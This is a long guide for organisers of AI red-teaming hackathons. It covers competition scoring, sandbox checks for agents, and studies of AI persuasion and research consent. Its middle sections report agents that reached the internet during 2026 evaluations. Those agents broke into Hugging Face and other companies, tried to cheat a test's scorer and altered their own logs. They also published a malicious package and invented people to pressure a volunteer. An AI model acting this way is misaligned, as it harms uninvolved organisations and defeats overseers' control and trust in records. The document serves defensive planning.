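Defenders learn more about deployed systems by attacking a realistic target, but those attacks are also more likely to work outside the event. Criminals can't use an attack on a puzzle that exists nowhere else, though companies may also learn almost nothing from it.

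The organiser can decide separately whether the model, the application around it, the data and the users are real. Singapore put two real, downloadable models inside simulated applications with invented data. Amazon used an unreleased model for realistic programming tasks. In a bug bounty on a live product, all four are usually real.

What participants learn depends on whether the weakness is in the application or the underlying model. The simplest application in Singapore had no meaningful safeguards, so an attack on it showed little beyond their absence. An attack that exploited the underlying model showed more about the products people use, and it could also work in other applications built on that model. Google and AI Singapore, which developed the two models, supported the challenge, so the people best placed to repair the models were already involved.

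Still, a real model doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Vietnamese participants found an approach that solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but it was not as successful when they tried it on versions of the applications in other regional languages. IMDA concluded that each language has its own weaknesses. The underlying model also differed between some countries, which could partly explain the result.

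An attack developed against an artificial model may still work on other models. Amazon shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament, partly to encourage attacks that worked against many defenders instead of exploiting one team's mistakes. This is a sensible way to learn about general weaknesses, but it rewards the attacks most likely to transfer to other models. Sahai and colleagues suspect that one weakness their attackers found, which appeared over several turns of conversation, also affects the way developers protect language models in general.

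How realistic the target should be therefore depends on whether someone can fix the flaws participants find. If a model's developer has agreed to receive the results and act on them, the organiser has good reason to use the real model. If nobody has agreed, or the flaw would take years to repair, a purpose-built target is safer. Participants may learn less from it, but they are less likely to leave with an attack that works on deployed systems.

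### Scoring the fix as well as the break

The scoring rules determine what participants produce. In Singapore, they earned points only for flags. A flag was worth 450 to 500 points to the first person who found it, and its value fell as others found it. Working out why an attack had succeeded took time and earned no points. IMDA collected explanations in a feedback session afterwards and recommended fixes in its report, such as filtering an application's output and testing each language with native speakers, but participants earned no points for proposing or trying such fixes.

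DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, scored repairs directly in its AI Cyber Challenge. Over two years, teams built AI systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of these systems, sets out the final scoring:

challenge score = accuracy × (discovery + repair + assessment + bundling)

A system earned points for finding flaws, repairing them, and correctly assessing reports of suspected flaws, and a bonus for submitting all three together for the same flaw. Wrong repairs lowered an accuracy factor that multiplied the rest of the score, so a team couldn't gain by sending in hundreds of guesses.

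A repair can block the attack that revealed a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers therefore inspected the repairs by hand after the competition instead of relying only on automatic tests.

Under the first version of the rules, used in the semifinal, a team had to demonstrate a flaw itself before it could earn points for repairing it. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition by people who took part in it, this disadvantaged systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the combined attacks from all the teams. A hackathon could use the final's rule so that a team that is poor at breaking chatbots could still win by protecting them.

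Repairing an AI model presents another difficulty, because a chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Amazon dealt with this by testing the defenders on ordinary programming tasks and harmless questions about security. It then reduced their scores if they had become less useful than the original model:

defender's score = share of attacks resisted × (usefulness ÷ 100)⁴

The score raises usefulness to the fourth power, so a defender that keeps 90% of its usefulness loses about a third of its score. In the first tournament, one team resisted 87.1% of attacks but retained only 74.66% of its usefulness, so it scored 27.06. It finished behind a team that resisted only 50.3% of attacks but lost no usefulness.

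Amazon penalized repetition by multiplying each attacker's success rate by a measure of how much its successful conversations differed from one another. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of conversations with a particular defender but scored only 11.42 because its attacks were too similar. The measure compared wording, so a team could raise its score by rephrasing an old idea. This scoring has a safety drawback, because it rewards teams for accumulating many working versions of an attack.

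The defenders improved by training on attacks from earlier rounds. According to the leaderboards, successful malicious requests across the five defenders fell from 587 in the first tournament to 178 in the third. Insecure code was harder to prevent. Attackers, whose methods were also improving, obtained it in 967 conversations in the first tournament, 1,378 in the second and 1,039 in the third.

This training gave attackers a reason to save their best ideas, because a team that did well in one tournament gave its opponents the material to defeat it in the next. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often and averaging rankings over several, so that hiding a technique brings less reward. A weekend hackathon has no next round, but its teams may still hold back techniques for a paper or a bug bounty. Awarding points for submitting an attack with a tested fix would give them a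 reason to share it.

Explanations are harder to score than fixes because no program can check whether a team understands why its attack worked. Expert judges can assess this, and Amazon used eight in its final, partly to judge how novel the attacks were. A good explanation helps defenders fix a whole class of flaws, but it can also help an attacker who could do nothing with a single string the company had already blocked. Judges should therefore be able to give an explanation full marks before anyone decides whether to publish it.

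## Keeping the exercise inside its sandbox

A stand-in target protects people only if the attacker stays inside the exercise. This is fairly easy when a person types messages to a chatbot, but harder when a team uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by running programs, opening files and, if it can, visiting websites. An agent that gets stuck may try something its makers never considered. In 2026, several agents attacked real companies this way.

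### Six guarantees and how to check them

A sandbox for AI agents has to guarantee six things, and an organiser can check all of them before the event.

| What the sandbox must guarantee | How to check it |
|---|---|
| No route to outside systems | From inside the sandbox, try to open a harmless page that the organiser controls, using every tool the agent will have. Every attempt should fail. |
| No real credentials | Search the sandbox's files and settings for passwords and access keys. |
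| No real people within reach | Confirm that the agent has no email, phone or social media account. Look up every invented name to see whether it belongs to someone. |
| Limits on time and spending | Set both limits very low, start a harmless task, and confirm that each limit ends it. |
| Complete logs | Carry out a short list of known actions and compare it with the log. Then try to change the log from inside. |
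| Someone able to stop it | Hold a drill in which the person on duty stops a running agent and a colleague confirms that nothing is still running. |

The first guarantee needs one exception, because the agent has to reach the model that controls it. Most teams use a model on a company's servers and identify themselves with a secret key. The guidance in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is to allow only this connection and keep the key outside the sandbox. A small program outside can hold the key, pass the agent's requests to the model and return the answers. The team should install any other software before the exercise starts.

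Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote guidance for organisations that test unreleased models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Anthropic asks them to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Few hackathon teams could do all this, but an organiser could have a specialist test a shared setup once, before the event.

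The organiser should also confirm that an agent can solve the task, because agents with impossible tasks often look for solutions elsewhere. The prompt should state limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the agent turns out to have access, the instruction still applies, but the false statement gives the agent a reason to think that any website it finds is part of the simulation.

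Invented company names also need care, because a name that is unused now may belong to someone in a few months. Addresses ending in ".test" are safer for a fictional company because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can register one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on sandboxes to contain them. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

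OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and wrongly believed that they kept agents off the internet. It also wrongly believed that agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

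OpenAI (2026) explains in its technical report that the two assumptions failed together because many of the sandboxes relied on the same supporting service and used the same credentials for it. Weaknesses in that service therefore affected runs that should have been independent.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Many agents believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

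The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service and took over parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

People could have stopped the testing earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but OpenAI reports that the on-call team saw no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

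OpenAI has since begun moving risky work to more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls, so that one compromised service can't provide access to the internet. It also requires monitoring of the reasoning its more capable models write while using tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A hackathon can copy that rule at no cost if the person on duty knows it and doesn't need anyone's permission to pause the exercise.

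OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has had the chance to improve the system since the incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse, and in any case OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests.

The incident also shows why agents must not be able to edit their own logs. The agents involved altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All the changes METR saw were small, but an organiser relying only on those transcripts would have had a false record of some actions.

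### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents, involving six runs, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the connection was open, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier.

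The three incidents harmed different organisations:

- The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude took credentials from the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
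- In the third, a model that couldn't reach its intended target searched the internet for alternatives and broke into another company's application.

At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had the logs, but nobody had examined them closely enough. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar criticised the delay of roughly three months and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A hackathon produces far fewer logs, so someone could read the record of outside connections every few hours.

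Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later revised that view, concluding that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and made the evidence clearer, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

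Another model had stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real, but when researchers repeated the situation, the model continued its attack in most cases. An organiser therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise.

Monitoring what an agent writes about its intentions is also not enough. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine transcripts afterwards, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A record of network connections depends less on what the agent writes. In a sandbox that should have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a reason to stop the run.

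Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them after its partners adopted the new guidance. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. A new program blocks an agent's escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

Meta had relied on the same false assumption. On 6 August it confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models was involved in an incident during a test by Irregular. In a statement carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Mann (2026), in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of Mann's unnamed sources claimed that the model also changed the outside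 company's internal systems, which Meta's published statement doesn't mention.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it checked the fictional company's name but missed the real web address. It has disabled that exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck invented names before each run.

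Irregular says a few of its customers were affected but, as The Record points out, has never given a total. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, all with the internet connection open, so the problem must have extended beyond one badly chosen name.

According to Irregular, such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, an organiser who watched 100 trial runs would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one. Trial runs are therefore a poor way to find an open connection, whereas the direct check in the table takes a minute.

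### An open connection left on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

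Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. These nine runs aren't all independent evidence, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer, who had not agreed to take part in any experiment, refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

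The sandbox barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break it, but AISI had misjudged what agents would do with the access it had chosen to give them. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by the intended route.

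The remedies therefore differ. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because AISI had given the agents internet access. AISI now requires a justification for any such access and is building controls that limit where agents can go online. It is also adding monitoring during runs and checks that each task is solvable. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

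### How far this applies to hackathons

Hackathons will probably have less trouble. Most teams use models with their normal safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The four incidents at Anthropic happened in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, which a team with a small budget and a weekend deadline is unlikely to attempt. Many projects also don't involve agents, and a benchmark that sends questions to a chatbot and counts the answers has little need for a sandbox.

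The hackathon has other weaknesses. Some teams will download a model whose safeguards someone has removed, as the organisers of the 2023 biology hackathon did. OpenAI expects openly available models to match its July models soon. A participant may also run an agent on an ordinary laptop that is logged in to email, a bank account and a university network. None of the laboratories' agents started with access like that.

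Supervision is the biggest difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had security staff and still discovered the problem late. At a hackathon, logging is left to the team, which may not do it, and its members can't monitor the exercise while they sleep. Time pressure is similar, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, about as long as a hackathon lasts. If specialists can leave a connection open under that deadline, a team of newcomers can too.

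An individual is also in a worse legal position, because a student whose AI agent broke into a stranger's system during a test would probably have no legal department to call. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter on cybersecurity policy, notes that the American and British laws against unauthorised computer access contain no exemption for good-faith research. US prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith researchers, but they can withdraw it, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits. Nobody has settled who is liable for a break-in by an agent under test.

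The 2026 cases are therefore mainly evidence that capable people misjudge their own sandboxes, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and Meta all believed that theirs were closed. They are weak evidence of how often a hackathon agent would attack someone. The sensible response is to require the six checks only from teams whose agents can run code or use the internet, and to give those teams a pre-tested setup.

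### Seventy sandboxes or one

Suppose that 70 teams each build their own sandbox, and that each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in the configuration. The 1% is purely illustrative. The chance that a given team makes no such mistake is 0.99, so the chance that at least one of the 70 does is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.505

or about 50%. A mistake doesn't have to lead to harm, because an agent still has to find the opening and do something damaging with it. If that happened in one of every 100 misconfigured sandboxes, the chance of harm at the event would be about 0.7%.

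Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one team's mistake doesn't change the chance that another team has made one, but hackathon teams copy the same starter template, follow the same tutorial and ask the same mentor, so their mistakes aren't independent. In the extreme case, all 70 teams use one template and the only possible mistake is in the template. The chance of any mistake then falls to 1%, but a mistake would expose all 70 teams. The average number of exposed teams is 0.7 in both cases (70 × 0.01).

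A single environment run by the organiser has the same all-or-nothing risk, but it is much easier to check. If a day of checking by a specialist cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of exposed teams falls from 0.7 to 0.07. The organiser also gets all the logs in one place and can stop any run.

A shared environment can connect teams that should be separate. OpenAI's agents found one another through a service their sandboxes shared, and a single exercise at Irregular caused problems for several customers.

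An organiser can test one template and give each team its own copy on a separate machine, with its own API key and spending limit. The copies should not share any storage or service that agents can write to, and the organiser should log each machine's activity from outside it. Someone who didn't build the template should test it, because a flaw in it would affect every team. If an agent misbehaves, the organiser can shut down that team's machine and let the other teams carry on.

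## Exercises that manipulate people

When a team tests a manipulative chatbot on a volunteer, a secure sandbox does not protect the volunteer's judgement from what the chatbot writes. Even on a laptop with no internet connection, the chatbot could leave someone with a false belief, a feeling of humiliation or less money. That person may be a stranger, a friend of the team, a judge who tries the demonstration, or the team member who plays the victim all weekend.

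Isolation still helps because it stops an agent from finding its own victims, as AISI's agent did when it pressured a software maintainer. But it doesn't protect the people the team invites to take part, and their susceptibility to manipulation can't be patched like a software flaw.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people think or do by giving them reasons they can weigh. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation means influencing people in a way that bypasses their judgement, for example by inventing a deadline or exploiting loneliness. The three can overlap; inventing a deadline, for instance, is both deceptive and manipulative.

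Suppose someone instructs a chatbot to convince people that the Moon landings were faked. The chatbot truthfully tells a user that NASA erased its original tapes of the first landing, but leaves out that copies of the broadcast survive. This is deception, because the purpose is to create a false belief. It is also manipulation, because it works only while the user is unaware of what the chatbot has left out. The case is hard to distinguish from persuasion because the statement is true and gives the user some reason to doubt the landing.

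Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and it works, though less well than lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. People's belief in the theories still rose by an average of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. A detector that looks for false statements would miss most of this manipulation.

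A team that has to label such messages can ask whether each message would still influence the person if they saw how it worked. A good argument would, but the remark about the tapes wouldn't. The question is less useful for open pressure, because a lonely user may know that a companion chatbot is making them feel guilty about logging off and stay anyway.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separately measures how often an AI system uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. A hackathon team needs both measures to make a claim about successful manipulation, because manipulative cues may not change anyone's mind and a large change may come from sound arguments.

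### Simulated users, volunteers and records

Teams can test manipulation in three ways, which differ in what they show and whom they put at risk.

| | Simulated users | Consenting volunteers | Records of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether a system tries to manipulate, and whether a detector notices | Whether it changes what people believe or do | What manipulation looks like in everyday use |
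| What it can't show | Whether people would fall for it | How people react when nobody is paying or watching them | Usually, whether the manipulation caused what people did next |
| Whom it can harm | Nobody directly | The volunteers, and anyone to whom they repeat a false claim | The people in the records, and people they mention |
| Review it needs | A hazard review of the results | Ethics review before recruitment, then informed consent and a debriefing | A check that the team may use the data, a privacy review and often an ethics review |

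The safest method is to use a simulated user, a language model that plays a customer, a voter or a patient. This can show whether the tested model will attempt manipulation at all, which is often the first thing to learn about it. Costello and colleagues had an automated judge decide this from a chatbot's first substantial reply. The judge agreed with human coders 84% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with one another.

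When the researchers asked for arguments in favour of a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21.4%. Those conversations involved real people. A team could look for a similar difference in an afternoon using simulated people, but could not learn from them how many real people would believe the arguments.

### Volunteers, consent and debriefing

Testing whether manipulation works on people requires human participants. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports a study of nearly 3,000 people in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The research is by Costello and colleagues, whose current paper covers four studies with 3,996 American adults. The newsletter's figure apparently refers to the three studies that used GPT-4o, which had 2,724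 participants in total.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people with ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. The conversations were short, with medians of five to ten minutes. Belief changed as follows:

| Version of GPT-4o | When arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
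|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the top two rows, the gap between promoting and debunking could be due to chance. Removing the safeguards also made little difference, because the standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In the fourth study, which compared newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this use.

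Some ratings changed much more than the average of 12 or 13 points. One participant's rating of the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 before the conversation to 99 after it. Without a correction, that person would have left almost certain of a false claim.

Costello and colleagues planned for this. Their consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory went through a debriefing that explained what had really happened. They read that the AI might have invented evidence and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new chatbot, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim.

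In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. The participant in the aircraft trails example ended at 10. The researchers collected these ratings immediately after the correction, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The correction may also work less well against paltering, which leaves few false claims to rebut.

The researchers also protected outsiders. To find out whether participants would spread the theories, the researchers had them write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them, so nothing false went online. MIT's ethics committee judged all four studies exempt from full review.

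Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a different approach to disclosure, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June and since revised. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems or human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments concerned British policy issues. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

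The AI systems still beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in the last experiment they raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers did, relative to a control group. Participants in that experiment decided how much of a real £1 bonus to donate, so nobody could lose more than a pound. A hackathon team could set a similar limit.

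The advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had made things up.

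Consent isn't enough, mainly because volunteers who agree to hear false claims can't tell afterwards which ones were false. As a result, a team that waits for complaints may not receive any.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from all participants and approval from an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and a review board at AISI. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the main paper describes no debriefing. When they contacted people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. A change that small in someone's view of a policy hardly harms them, and there may be no correct opinion to restore. Even a small lasting effect would be harder to excuse if it concerned a health claim.

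Other studies show how to tell participants the truth at the end. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants whether the persuader was human and gave them the correct answers to the quiz questions they had discussed. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) read and responded to a conversation with an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. The conversation was about a fictional everyday situation. The consent form said that it left out some details, warned of mildly persuasive language and allowed people to stop at any time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the incentive.

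A fictional situation is probably the best choice for a hackathon, because a volunteer who falls for a trick in a story loses nothing in real life. The team also needs a way to send the correction to anyone who closes the window halfway through, and it should recruit only adults.

The difficulty is ethics review. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had approval from three bodies. An internal committee chaired by independent academics oversaw Google DeepMind's nine studies, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India. No such committee will consider a new proposal overnight during a hackathon. An organiser who wants experiments with volunteers should get approval weeks earlier for one standard design, with fixed consent and debriefing texts, and let teams vary only the parts the reviewers have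 agreed to. Teams that want something else can use simulated users.

### Two projects from 2024

Apart's AI and Democracy hackathon in 2024 produced 23 entries. Two of the four winners show how teams handled these questions before the organisers had settled on rules.

"Artificial Advocates" was about the public comments that US federal agencies invite on proposed rules. Sam Patterson and three teammates demonstrated that AI could produce large numbers of realistic comments and forge polished ones in the name of an influential organisation. They showed samples to 38 people, who were often unsure which comments were genuine. The result is rough because so few people took part. If each had answered one yes-or-no question and half had been right, the margin of error would have been about 16 percentage points.

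The survey was a low-risk way to involve people, since asking them to judge whether a comment looks genuine doesn't mislead them about anything important or require sending a forgery to a real agency. The forgeries are more worrying, because the team's work went online with code, and its tool could make a comment look like an organisation's official letter. That feature is more useful to a forger than to someone trying to detect forgeries.

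The other project, Mayowa Osibodu's "Jekyll and HAIde", was a tool that found misinformation in a text and wrote two replies, a "white-hat" one that countered it and a "black-hat" one that amplified it. Osibodu published code and a report, which discussed ways to reduce the risk. According to the project's subtitle, the better a model is at identifying misinformation, the more effective it is at making it worse.

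The tool showed that one system could do both jobs, but not that the black-hat replies worked on anyone. Commenters on the winning entries suggested checking the accuracy of the replies, and one suggested measuring the tool's effect on what social media users post, but didn't mention consent. Costello and colleagues later studied a similar question with volunteers and mock posts, and found that debunking changed what people were willing to share far more than promotion did. A few months after the hackathon, researchers in Switzerland studied a similar question on social media without asking for consent.

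### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum's members and volunteer moderators didn't know, and neither did Reddit. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

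The team also used a second AI model to guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the replies could appeal to them personally. In its instructions to that model, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces, the team falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

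The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes statements in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the experiment. They wrote that people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that revealing the AI would have made the study unworkable. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They also argued that their findings could help online communities protect their members from malicious uses of AI, and that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports.

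Experiments with paid volunteers have limited realism because the volunteers know they are being studied. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that a 14-minute conversation, the median length in their policy experiments, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The objections are stronger. In an interview for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explained when researchers may go ahead without consent:

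- The study exposes people only to the kind of risk they meet in daily life.
- No other method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the waiver.
- The researchers tell people as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst would also have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, much as they would ask a school before studying its pupils. She thought the fake trauma counsellor probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted she might not have foreseen this if she had reviewed the plan.

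It is also doubtful that the experiment met the requirement that no other method would do. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues later showed that researchers can get people's consent to take part in a study without telling them whether the persuader is human. Neither method exactly reproduces a live forum, but the Zurich experiment wasn't a clean test of one either. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticises the team for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts. It also objects that the team switched from the values-based arguments the ethics board had approved to personalised replies without asking the board again.

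Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Debriefing a person can correct their false belief but can't easily restore that trust.

The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. After the disclosure, the university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but at first called the risks minimal and declined to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. An organiser who appoints an ethics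 reviewer for a hackathon should therefore give that person the power to stop a project.

### Records of real conversations

Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, which were then used for a safer kind of research. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed a personal or professional identity for the author, and 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed or of another group. Nearly 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI system doesn't have.

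No volunteer study could have shown how AI systems behave in a live forum with so few restrictions. But the release doesn't identify which model wrote each comment, and counting tactics can't show which ones changed anyone's mind.

Jaidka and Ahmed treated their study as exempt from ethics review because the comments were public, machine-generated and contained no identifying information. That is reasonable for most of the text, but the comments answered real people, sometimes quoted them, and in some cases drew on guesses about their ethnicity or politics, so they can still reveal something about those people. The fact that the comments were public also doesn't settle the legal question. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users.

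Private chat logs are more sensitive. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they mention relatives who never gave consent. The January 2026 hackathon invited teams to analyse such logs, but the event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance doesn't mention consent, privacy or ethics review.

Unless the organiser arranges otherwise, only the team members review such an exercise during a weekend hackathon, and they are working to a deadline and competing for a prize. A student's university may have an ethics board, but it won't meet before Sunday, and participants without an institution have no board. Judges see the project when it is finished.

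Careful researchers spend a lot of time removing identifying details from transcripts. For *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), they went through every transcript to do this. A team that spent 30 seconds on each of 10,000 chat logs would need 83 hours, which is longer than the hackathon. Sending the logs to a commercial AI model would save time, but it would also pass the personal data to another company.

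Even experienced groups disagree about whether to release transcripts. Costello and colleagues put their conversations online for anyone to browse. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples and withheld the rest for two reasons. Transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect, even anonymized ones, to train a more persuasive model.

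An organiser can choose a few datasets, check their terms of use and remove personal details before anyone signs up. Teams that bring their own records should have to explain where the records came from and whether the people in them agreed to this use. If a team can't answer, the organiser should not allow the records to be used.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU AI Act contains a ban on manipulative AI, Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

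- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
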